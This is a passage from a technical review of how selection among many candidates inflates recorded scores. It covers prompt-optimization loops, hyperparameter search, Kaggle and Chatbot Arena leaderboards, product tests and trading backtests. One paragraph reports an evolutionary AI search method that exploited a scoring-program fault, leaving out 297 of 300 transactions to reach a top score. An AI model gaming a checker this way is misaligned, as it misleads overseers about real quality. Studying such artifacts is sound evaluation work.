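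The theory also predicts that reshuffling benefits holdout most. With a 20% holdout, two configurations share on average only a fifth of their validation items after reshuffling. Cross-validation scores every configuration on every item whatever the split, so reshuffling changes little.

In the experiments with ROC AUC, reshuffled holdout often matched ordinary five-fold cross-validation on test data, with a fifth of the training runs. With log loss, reshuffling rarely helped, and it usually made results worse on small datasets.

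In Schneider and colleagues' re-analysis, the effect of reshuffling depended on the setting. For holdout with ROC AUC, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and test regret by 0.6 points, but raised inflation by 5.5 points. Across all settings combined, it slightly increased overtuning and had no clear effect on test regret.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, so it could adapt its candidates to chance patterns in the validation set. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this effect on 64 datasets. They ran random search and Bayesian optimization 100 times on each dataset, with 250 candidates per run.

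To separate adaptation from ordinary selection, they averaged the inflation of all candidates proposed at a given step, whether or not the search kept them. In random search, this average stays near zero. In Bayesian optimization, it rose as the search went on, because new candidates resemble earlier ones that scored well and so share some of their chance inflation. On one dataset, it reached about 0.8 points with holdout and 0.5 with ten-fold cross-validation. The trend was statistically significant on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes and 16 of 19 with more, but on only 3 of 16 with numeric targets.

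With holdout validation, the final configurations from Bayesian optimization had an average inflation of 3.3 points on the two-class datasets. Schröder and colleagues also varied the size of the validation set on four datasets. On one of them, the inflation from Bayesian optimization was 1.1 times that from random search with 100 validation items, and 3.3 times with 5,000. They see this as a sign that adaptation persists even with large validation sets. Part of the increase in the ratio may instead arise because Bayesian optimization mostly tries good configurations, which differ little in true quality. In the normal model, smaller differences in true quality make inflation fall more slowly as the validation set grows.

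Bayesian optimization found better configurations than random search despite the higher inflation. Nagler and colleagues found the same with this program and one other, although reshuffling narrowed the gap. In the re-analysis, Bayesian optimization made overtuning slightly more common but reduced its relative size by about a quarter. These searches kept the configuration with the best recorded score, so choosing by posterior mean might have improved their results further.

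### Early stopping

In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed stopping Bayesian optimization once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the incumbent's score. Schneider and colleagues tested this rule in new runs with five-fold cross-validation. It reduced the odds of overtuning by 42%, but the final configuration was worse on test data nearly as often as it was better. Stopping early saves computing time and avoids some harmful replacements, but it also misses some real improvements.

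### A separate set for the final choice

Lévesque tested another remedy in 2018 while tuning support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets. The search set aside extra data and used them only to choose the final configuration. According to Schneider and colleagues, this made the results worse because it left less data for the search itself. Rescoring the leading candidates works well when fresh items are easy to get, as in the earlier example with 20,000 answers, but in Lévesque's experiments the reserved items had to be taken from the data available for training and validation.

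## Experiments with language models that revise their own prompts

Most of the searches in the hyperparameter logs picked configurations at random. A language model that revises its own prompt (the text that tells it how to do a task) instead builds each candidate from the best-scoring prompt so far. Several groups ran such searches in 2026 and measured the results on held-out questions.

The search usually starts from a simple instruction such as "Classify the question." A proposer, often the same model that answers the questions, receives a few questions that the answering model got wrong and writes new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a small selection set. Under greedy acceptance, the highest-scoring new version replaces the incumbent if its score is higher.

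### A pre-registered study

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and methods before starting their main study of 336 runs. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs had finished, and later changed it only to fix an output error.

Most of the runs used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for; Banking77, which involves matching messages from bank customers to 77 purposes; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both models worked on TREC and only the smaller one on the other two tasks, which makes four settings.

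In each of 20 rounds, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stayed the same throughout the run. Hu and Tang measured true quality on 600 held-out questions and repeated each combination of setting, selection set and replacement rule with eight random seeds. The table shows the average results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

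| Setting | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 64 | True gain, 256 | Final inflation, 16 questions | Final inflation, 64 | Final inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

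The final recorded score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and nearly significant on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

As a rough check, the earlier formulas for the normal model imply that sixteen times as many questions should divide the inflation by about 4 to 16, depending on how much the candidates really differ. The inflation fell by a factor of 4 on GSM8K, 5 on Banking77 and 12 to 13 on TREC. The TREC factors are uncertain because the inflation remaining with 256 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points.

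On TREC, the larger selection set also produced better instructions. With the larger set, the true gain was 10.5 points higher for the smaller model and 6.4 points higher for the larger model, and the result was better in 15 of the 16 pairs of runs. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. No rule gained more than 3.1 points there on average, so there was little improvement for a more accurate test to identify.

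The TREC gains are large partly because the starting instruction works badly, giving the smaller model an accuracy of only 10.5%. Hu and Tang's own instruction, which defined all 50 types, raised this to 11.3%. The loop's instructions, which described broad categories, gave examples and specified the output format, did far better.

On Banking77, true quality stopped improving. With 16 questions, the recorded score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points in three exploratory runs, but the main study did not reproduce that loss. The main study's result is good evidence that a score can be greatly inflated without the solution getting worse.

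### How often rewrites help

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the loop rejected, on held-out questions. The table gives some of the results, including results from runs with a 14-billion-parameter proposer and with the newer model Qwen3.5-4B.

| Model and task | First rewrites that helped | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect of later rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
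| 1.5B, TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
| 7B, TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| 14B writing for 1.5B, TREC | 75% | 9% | −11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 |

The first-round percentages are rough because each comes from one or two rounds of about four rewrites. The 14B proposer hardly improved the later figures, but it led to larger final gains on TREC (26 to 33 points), so a search can do well even if it rejects most of its proposals.

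Greedy acceptance let through some of the harmful rewrites. In 32 runs of the main study with 16 selection questions, it made 69 replacements, and 19 of them (28%) lowered held-out accuracy. With 256 selection questions, it made 150 replacements, and 33% lowered held-out accuracy. This share did not fall, because a larger selection set also lets through many tiny changes, and 600 held-out questions are too few to tell whether these help or harm. The share of replacements that lowered held-out accuracy by at least 1.8 points fell from 19% to 11%.

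### Evidence on lock-in

In the first round, no earlier choice has used the selection set, so the normal model behind Proposition 1 should apply. Hu and Tang used a prior from separate pilot runs to predict how far an accepted rewrite's measured gain would exceed its true gain. They did the same for rewrites that replaced an incumbent the loop had already selected, although the model doesn't strictly cover this case because it assumes fresh questions.

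| Selection questions | First round, observed | First round, predicted | Later, observed | Later, predicted for fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The first-round averages match the predictions well, but the predictions were far off in some single settings. With 16 questions, the smaller model's predicted overstatement was 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, while the measured overstatement was 1.9 and 12.9. Each measured figure is an average over only four to six replacements.

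Scores overstated the gains from later replacements by about half as much as the model predicts for fresh questions. Lock-in would have this effect, since an incumbent whose score is already inflated by luck is hard to beat through more luck. With 16 questions, inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

It is less clear whether lock-in made the search miss real improvements. In the runs that scored every rewrite, 61% of first-round candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, but only 1.7% did in rounds 11 to 20. On held-out questions, the share that beat the incumbent fell less, from 50% to 16%. But most of the late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error, so they may not be real. The share with larger improvements fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the selection-set share.

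Hu and Tang also tried drawing 64 fresh selection questions in every round, so that an incumbent could not keep a lucky score. On TREC, three such runs made 33 replacements, compared with 16 in three runs that reused their questions. The average true gain was 14.4 points with fresh questions and 21.3 with reused ones. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which stored scores kept out harmful proposals. But the evidence is weak because there were so few runs, and those with fresh questions also had fewer usable candidates per round.

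### Stricter replacement rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with the select-then-confirm rule described earlier and two other strict rules. Their Bayes rule used the prior from the pilot runs and accepted a rewrite only if its posterior mean and measured gain were both positive. The other rule used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions answered correctly under exactly one of the two instructions. At the 5% level, the test requires at least five wins and no losses. The table adds up the results of the four settings with 16 selection questions.

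| Rule | Replacements in 32 runs | Harmful replacements | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 69 | 19 | 7.2 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Bayes rule | 50 | 15 | 5.0 |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |

All three rules made fewer harmful replacements than greedy acceptance, but none led to better instructions overall. The difference between select-then-confirm and greedy acceptance could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the Bayes rule runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better than greedy acceptance, so a useful benefit in these settings is unlikely. The Bayes rule did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run. McNemar's test missed most of the available gain on TREC but did well on Banking77, where the best policy was to change almost nothing.

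The rules did help with single decisions on fresh questions. When Hu and Tang replayed individual rounds with 16 such questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the Bayes rule raised it by 0.28. The Bayes rule did better mainly because it accepted a rewrite in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. More than half of the rewrites that each rule accepted were harmful.

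This advantage probably disappears in whole runs because lock-in already keeps out most candidates, which leaves a stricter threshold fewer bad replacements to prevent.

The Bayes rule also needs a suitable prior. In the replayed decisions, a prior from the other model on the same task worked almost as well, gaining 0.25 points on average. A prior from a different task gained only 0.04 points, which avoided the loss from greedy acceptance but was no better than rejecting everything.

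### Better starting instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2

Starting from a one-sentence instruction, Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, nearly all in the first round. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction that the model had written in an earlier run.

They also tested two published prompt optimizers, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the instructions. In GEPA, the larger model reviews mistakes made on small batches of training questions and revises the instruction. GEPA returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed collection of instructions, 16 in this experiment, then uses Bayesian optimization to choose among them.

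| Search and starting point | Task | Reported gain, 16 questions | True gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | True gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, competent instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, competent instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
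| GEPA, strong program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, every reported gain was too high, by more than 10 points in six of the eight rows. With 256 questions, no reported gain was more than 4 points too high. The comparison for the greedy loop is exploratory, because Hu and Tang decided to add four of its eight runs after seeing the first four.

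Using the larger set of questions doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC, from 5.8 to 11.4 points, and the larger set did better with all five seeds. Each search made 24 trials whatever the size of the set, so the larger set required 16 times as many answers. GEPA had a fixed budget of answers, so it had the trade-off described earlier between more search and a better test. From the one-sentence start, GEPA collected an average of 91 programs with 16 questions and 9 with 256. The search with 16 questions also required about ten times as many calls to the model that writes the instructions.

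Proposition 1 underestimates the overstatement for GEPA. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. The formula covers a single choice among candidates, but GEPA had already used the same validation questions to decide which earlier programs to build on. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 questions, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, but the actual figure was 5.5. Ties may explain this, since six to nine candidates shared the top score in some MIPROv2 runs and the normal model has no ties.

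GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so these results do not cast doubt on them. The problem arises when a user takes the optimizer's validation score as a measure of progress.

### Checking a gain on 64 new questions

Hu and Tang also tested how well a few new questions can correct the reported gain. They took the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds, scored both on questions that the search had not used to choose between instructions, and compared the gain with that on 300 other held-out questions. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection questions. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes bias and random error.

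| Estimate of the gain | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded gain | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Recorded gain after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Gain on 16 new questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Gain on 64 new questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Gain on 128 new questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Checking both instructions on 64 questions takes 128 answers, a tenth as many as the search used to score its candidates. Increasing the selection set from 16 to 64 questions quadruples the number of answers the search needs, and the recorded gain still has a typical error of 9.0 points. Shrinkage removes most of the average bias without any new questions, but in individual settings it left a bias between −8.5 and +5.8 points. It also can't correct for luck shared by all the candidates in a round.

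A check on 64 questions will reveal a report that is 20 points too high, but it can't establish a gain of a few points, because the typical error is nearly as large as the average true gain in these runs (6.2 points). According to Hu and Tang, establishing such a small gain would take a few hundred questions.

### The PACE experiments

ZayxShawn's experiments with the sequential betting rule PACE suggest that greedy acceptance does more damage. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the loop scored the edited prompt on 40 selection questions. ZayxShawn audited each replacement on another 120 questions and calls it false if it did not raise accuracy on them.

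The controlled experiment made one large improvement possible by including a harmful instruction in the starting prompt. Deleting it raised accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 points. In the other experiment, no large improvement was available, but the model sampled its answers randomly, as deployed models usually do, so the same prompt could score differently each time.

| Experiment | Model | Replacements per run, greedy | False replacements, greedy | Change in accuracy, greedy | Change in accuracy, PACE |
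|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | +57 |
| Planted improvement | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | +74 |
| Random answers | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0 |
| Random answers | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | −1 |
| Random answers | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With the planted improvement, PACE accepted only the one good edit in every run. It used about 18% fewer selection answers than greedy acceptance because it could stop each comparison early. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions chose equally well, so these runs show the value of requiring strong evidence but don't show any special advantage of betting.

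The evidence that PACE leads to better prompts is weaker. With the 1.5B model, the two rules did equally well. With the 3B model, PACE's average gain was 20 points higher, but greedy acceptance's gains had a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs, and ZayxShawn treats the difference as within the noise. With random answers, greedy acceptance lowered the 0.5B model's score by 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 over three runs. The drop for the 1.5B model was smaller than its spread between runs.

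ZayxShawn also tested a less harmful planted instruction, whose removal raised accuracy by about 18 points. Greedy acceptance achieved the full 18 points, although 17% of its replacements were harmful. PACE achieved 14, missing part of the real gain because its sequential test is designed to avoid false replacements.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Greedy acceptance erred at fairly similar rates across the studies. In the experiment with a planted improvement, 33% of replacements lowered accuracy for the 1.5B model and 10% for the 3B model, compared with about 30% in Hu and Tang's runs. The remaining false replacements in the PACE experiment left the audit score unchanged. With only 120 audit questions, many of the labels for small edits must be wrong. If an edit changes the correctness of 10% of answers, its measured effect has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

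The studies differ more in what a strict rule can miss. An improvement of more than 50 points is easy to detect with 40 questions and leaves little else to gain. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, the first round produced only about half of the final gain for the Qwen2.5 models. The rest came from later improvements, which a strict rule with 16 questions often rejects. When they replayed single decisions with 16 questions, PACE's test gained only 0.02 points per decision because it accepted almost nothing. With 128 questions, it gained 0.43 points, slightly less than the 0.50 for greedy acceptance.

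In ZayxShawn's second experiment, greedy acceptance replaced the incumbent 13 to 21 times per run, compared with about 3 times in the controlled experiment and 2 to 5 in Hu and Tang's main study. Randomness in the answers probably explains the difference. Hu and Tang's models normally gave the same answer every time, and the loop stored each score. If the loop instead retests the incumbent in every round, lock-in no longer protects the search.

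The clearest loss of accuracy occurred in the 0.5B model, which is smaller than any Hu and Tang tested. ZayxShawn found no loss in the 3B model, even though all of its replacements counted as false. Many prompt edits seem to make little difference to a more capable model.

The two studies also use different measures of success. ZayxShawn mainly counts false replacements, which matter to someone who has to review every change or wants a stable system. Hu and Tang compare final accuracy, which may be higher if a search accepts some harmful edits when a stricter rule would also reject larger improvements.

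### SIREN and the choice of what to report

Zhang and colleagues studied how to report the result of a prompt search after it ends. Their method, SIREN, repeatedly splits a set of new questions, as described earlier. They tested it on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, with 11 open-weight models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 cases.

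The test in each case was whether the reported score correctly showed that the searched prompts were better or worse than the default prompt. SIREN was right in 167 cases. Reporting the highest score on the new questions was right in only 109, and that score differed from the reference value by an average of 1.85 points.

But the reference value was the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule, which is close to the shortlist's average and so is normally below the quality of the best prompt. In ten repetitions of one search, the returned prompt scored 0.8 points higher on average than the weighted rule. When Zhang and colleagues gave each method its own target, the highest score and SIREN were right equally often, in 165 cases, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points.

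The figure of 0.22 points may be too favourable to the highest score. The researchers simulated new data by resampling the questions they already had, and treated each prompt's average on the full set as its true quality, so any luck a prompt had on those questions was counted as quality.

A separate simulation shows that the bias can be large when the candidates are equally good. With 50 such candidates and 500 questions, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and a conventional 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

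### Audits of related searches

Another way to detect false progress is to run a search in which no progress is possible. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) proposes running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help, so that any measured gain is spurious. If errors are independent, a loop that tries 25 useless proposals will accept 2.9 of them on average, according to the theory of records. A control run is more informative than this calculation because it includes the shared errors and near-copies of the real search.

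The same idea applies to models that learn from their own answers. *Phantom Gains* (2026) audits such self-training methods against a measured baseline of no progress, and Hu and Tang cite it as evidence that the measured gains can be artifacts of the evaluation. One of its tests measured how often the models refused requests outside their training domain, but repeat runs did not reproduce the result.

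In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared searches that rewrite an agent's harness with simpler methods that use the same amount of computation, such as making more attempts at each task. A harness is the prompts and code through which a language model uses tools and carries out tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, harness evolution did no better than the simpler methods, and the evolved harnesses carried over poorly to held-out tasks. But evolving a harness for a specific task beat the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. A rising score during the search is therefore not enough to show whether the changes to the harness were worth the computation they required.

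Comparisons between search methods can also depend on luck. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that use a language model to evolve programs. Each method was run 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. On Cloudcast, where the goal is a cheap plan for sending data between computing centres, the method EvoX had the worst average result for a single run but the best result when the user kept the best of 40 runs. Scores on this task have no random error, so the reversal came from variation between runs. The ranking for 40 runs is uncertain because it depends on only the best run of each method.

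The highest score on another task came from a fault in the scoring program. The task was to schedule 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, to finish as quickly as possible, but the program did not check that a schedule included all of them. A method called AdaEvolve found a schedule with only one transaction from each batch, leaving out the other 297. It scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule scored 4,386.

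Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick, so a researcher who made three runs would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. Those two runs also raised the method's average enough to rank it first for a single run. If both scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, less than either rival's average. Rescoring the winner on new workloads with the same scoring program would not have revealed the fault.

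## Leaderboards, product tests and trading strategies in use

Contest entrants, model developers, product teams and traders all try many candidates and keep the one that scores best. In each field, researchers have compared the winners' scores with separate or later measurements. Scores in large machine-learning contests hardly dropped, while trading strategies lost most of their measured advantage.

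### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, the contest website whose submissions Blum and Hardt replayed to test the Ladder, randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to. They see their public scores during the competition but their private scores only at the end, so the public part serves as a selection set and the private part as a held-out set.

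In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap over all submissions was within about 2 percentage points. The public score was lower than the private score about as often as it was higher.

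An average over all submissions is a poor guide to the winners, so they also looked at the top 10% by public score. The table shows the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. Its last column uses the earlier √(2 ln N) bound to give the most that luck could add, on average, to the best score if no submission depended on earlier scores.

| Competition | Submissions | Public test items | Public score of the top 10% | Limit on inflation (points) |
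|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | About right | 0.5 |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | About 1 point too high | 0.9 |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | About 1 point too low | 4.0 |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | About right | 0.3 |

Three of these test sets are so large that luck could add less than a point to a score, even after thousands of submissions. The good result in the speech competition is more informative because its public set was small enough to allow a larger gap.

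Contestants could have inflated their public scores more by exploiting the scoring deliberately. If the voting competition's answers had been coin flips, Zheng's majority-vote trick with 35,247 guesses would have raised the public score from 50% to about 62%. Ordinary contestants are trying to solve the problem, and they can test ideas on their own labelled training data, so they rely less on the public score.

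Another likely reason is that the models are similar. Many contestants use the same software libraries, so their submissions get many of the same items wrong. As in the earlier example of near-copies, these shared errors give no submission an advantage. Mania and colleagues made this argument in 2019 for widely reused test sets in general.

Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting. They calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. The gaps for each team's first submission matched this calculation best and those for the top 10% matched it worst, the order that selection would produce. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, and with hundreds of thousands of items even a negligible gap is statistically significant.

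The five competitions with larger gaps had unusual test sets. One was not split randomly, and three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective sample was much smaller than 4,000. The gap shrank among the very best submissions in these competitions, whereas selection would have made it grow. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. At that size, the best of 1,000 equally good submissions with independent errors would score at most about 1.6 points too high on average.

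### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another wins about 64% of the contests between them.

Developers can also test unreleased versions under code names and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They identified the developers by asking each model who made it, so some attributions may be wrong.

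A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested that testing several versions and keeping the best score can raise a developer's result considerably, but the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena, which operates the site, disagreed. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck in the votes with real differences between versions. Those differences matter because a leaderboard is partly meant to identify a developer's best version.

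The normal model can separate the two. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points, and use a 20-point spread in true quality as an example. The table applies κ_N to these figures.

| Versions tested | Spread of true quality | Winner's lead over the average version | Part of the lead due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 27 | 20 | 42 | 4 |
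| 50 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 20 | 47 | 4 |

If the versions differ this much, testing many of them gives a large advantage, but nine-tenths of that advantage is real quality as the voters judge it. The operator is therefore right that the inflation is modest. Singh and colleagues' concern about fairness is still reasonable, because a developer who submits one version can rank below a slightly weaker rival who submits the best of 27.

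They also ran a small test on the real site. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete there, and they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 20 points in each direction, so the gap is unremarkable, as the operator pointed out, but a developer can still select for this kind of luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap is probably real.

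Votes cast after the release are a fresh measurement, and the operator argues that they quickly remove the bias. How quickly depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it adds 2,000 fresh votes to the 3,000 that influenced the choice, 60% of the inflation remains, whereas using only the fresh votes removes it all.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model privately. The site marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The policy does not set a fixed limit on private versions or require publication of every score, both of which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

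Private testing can also show a developer what voters ask. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On a test of 500 Arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed rival rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objects that the test doesn't measure the effect on human votes, because a language model judged it. The experiment still shows how a model can get better at one kind of prompt without getting better in general. New votes on similar prompts would confirm such a gain.

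A leaderboard's top rank is also fragile when the top two models are almost tied. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Choosing the wrong model in a near tie makes little difference.

### Adding up the gains from product tests

Online companies test a new feature by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. If the feature does significantly better, the company launches it. The current product is the incumbent in a search that tests every candidate on fresh data. The company may add up the measured gains to estimate how much its product has improved.

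Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this sum at the holiday rental company Airbnb. Suppose feature i has a true effect a_i, its measured effect has a normal error with standard deviation σ_i, and the company launches it if the measured effect exceeds c_i. The sum over the launched features is then too high by an average of

Σ σ_i φ((c_i − a_i)/σ_i),

where φ is again the standard normal density. The sum runs over every feature tested, including the rejected ones, because each had some chance of a launch through luck.

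Suppose a company tests 100 features that would each raise bookings by 0.1%. Each test has a standard error of 0.2%, and the company launches a feature if its measured effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It will launch about seven features, whose measured effects will total 3.5% although their true effects total only 0.7%. With four times as many users per test, it would launch about 17, with a measured total of 4.2% and a true total of 1.7%. The larger tests reduce the total overstatement only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.5 percentage points, but they more than double the true gain.

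The true effects are unknown, so Lee and Shen put the measured effects into the formula, which gives only a rough correction. In the first example, it subtracts 3.3 points on average, but the overstatement is 2.7, so the corrected total is 0.2% instead of 0.7%. It subtracts too little if most true effects are close to the launch threshold.

A company can check the total by keeping a small holdout group of users who get none of the new features. When Airbnb did this, the corrected total was closer to the holdout result than the raw sum was. A single comparison is weak evidence because holdout groups are usually small. If the company in the first example held back 5% of its users for the length of one test, the holdout estimate would have a standard error of about 0.5%. That is precise enough to reject a total of 3.5%, but not to distinguish 0.7% from zero.

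The holdout result can differ from the sum for reasons other than selection. Two features may solve the same problem, so together they achieve less than their separate effects suggest. Users may also lose interest in a feature once it is no longer new.

More recent corrections use shrinkage. The Amazon paper *Overcoming the winners curse* adds up the posterior means of the launched features instead of their measured effects. In *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) adjust the shrinkage separately for each experiment to make the result less sensitive to the prior. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a response to Airbnb's work, Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which estimates the prior from all the experiments together. In the example, fitting such a model would show that the 100 effects hardly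 differ and would put each at about 0.1%, which gives roughly the right total.

### Trading strategies after the backtest

A backtest calculates how much a trading strategy would have earned on past prices. Traders often score it by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. A yearly Sharpe ratio near 1 looks attractive, but the ratio measured in a backtest over y years has a standard error of roughly 1/√y. The best of N independent, worthless strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of about κ_N/√y. With five years of data, 45 strategies are enough to raise this to 1.

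*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a high backtest score is easy to reach after trying relatively few configurations. It adds that analysts rarely report how many they tried, so investors can't tell how much to discount the result.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, compared the backtests of 888 trading strategies with at least six months of later performance. Users had written the strategies on Quantopian, a trading platform that logged their backtests. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies whose authors had run more backtests.

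The low figure partly reflects noise in the later returns, since a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the errors are independent, the share of variation in one measurement explained by another is the product of their reliabilities. With five years of backtest data and six months of later data, this share would be 28% if true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, but only 1.3% if the standard deviation were 0.3. The result therefore suggests that the strategies differed little in true quality, or that their quality changed.

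The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of selection, because a general change in the market wouldn't depend on how often an author had tested a strategy. But authors who run many backtests may also write more complicated strategies, so the link isn't conclusive.

Complex strategies seem to lose more of their backtested performance in live trading than simple ones. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarizes a 2017 study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of about 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading, and the fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. A complex strategy has more settings to tune, so its designers have probably tried more versions, but the number of tries is unknown.

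### Selection or changed conditions

A winner's score can also fall because conditions changed after it was chosen. Kaggle's private scores largely rule this out because they and the public scores come from a random split of the same data. A company can largely rule it out in a product test by choosing features on one random half of the users and measuring them on the other half. Later returns on a trading strategy can't rule it out because they come from a different period than the returns used to choose the strategy.

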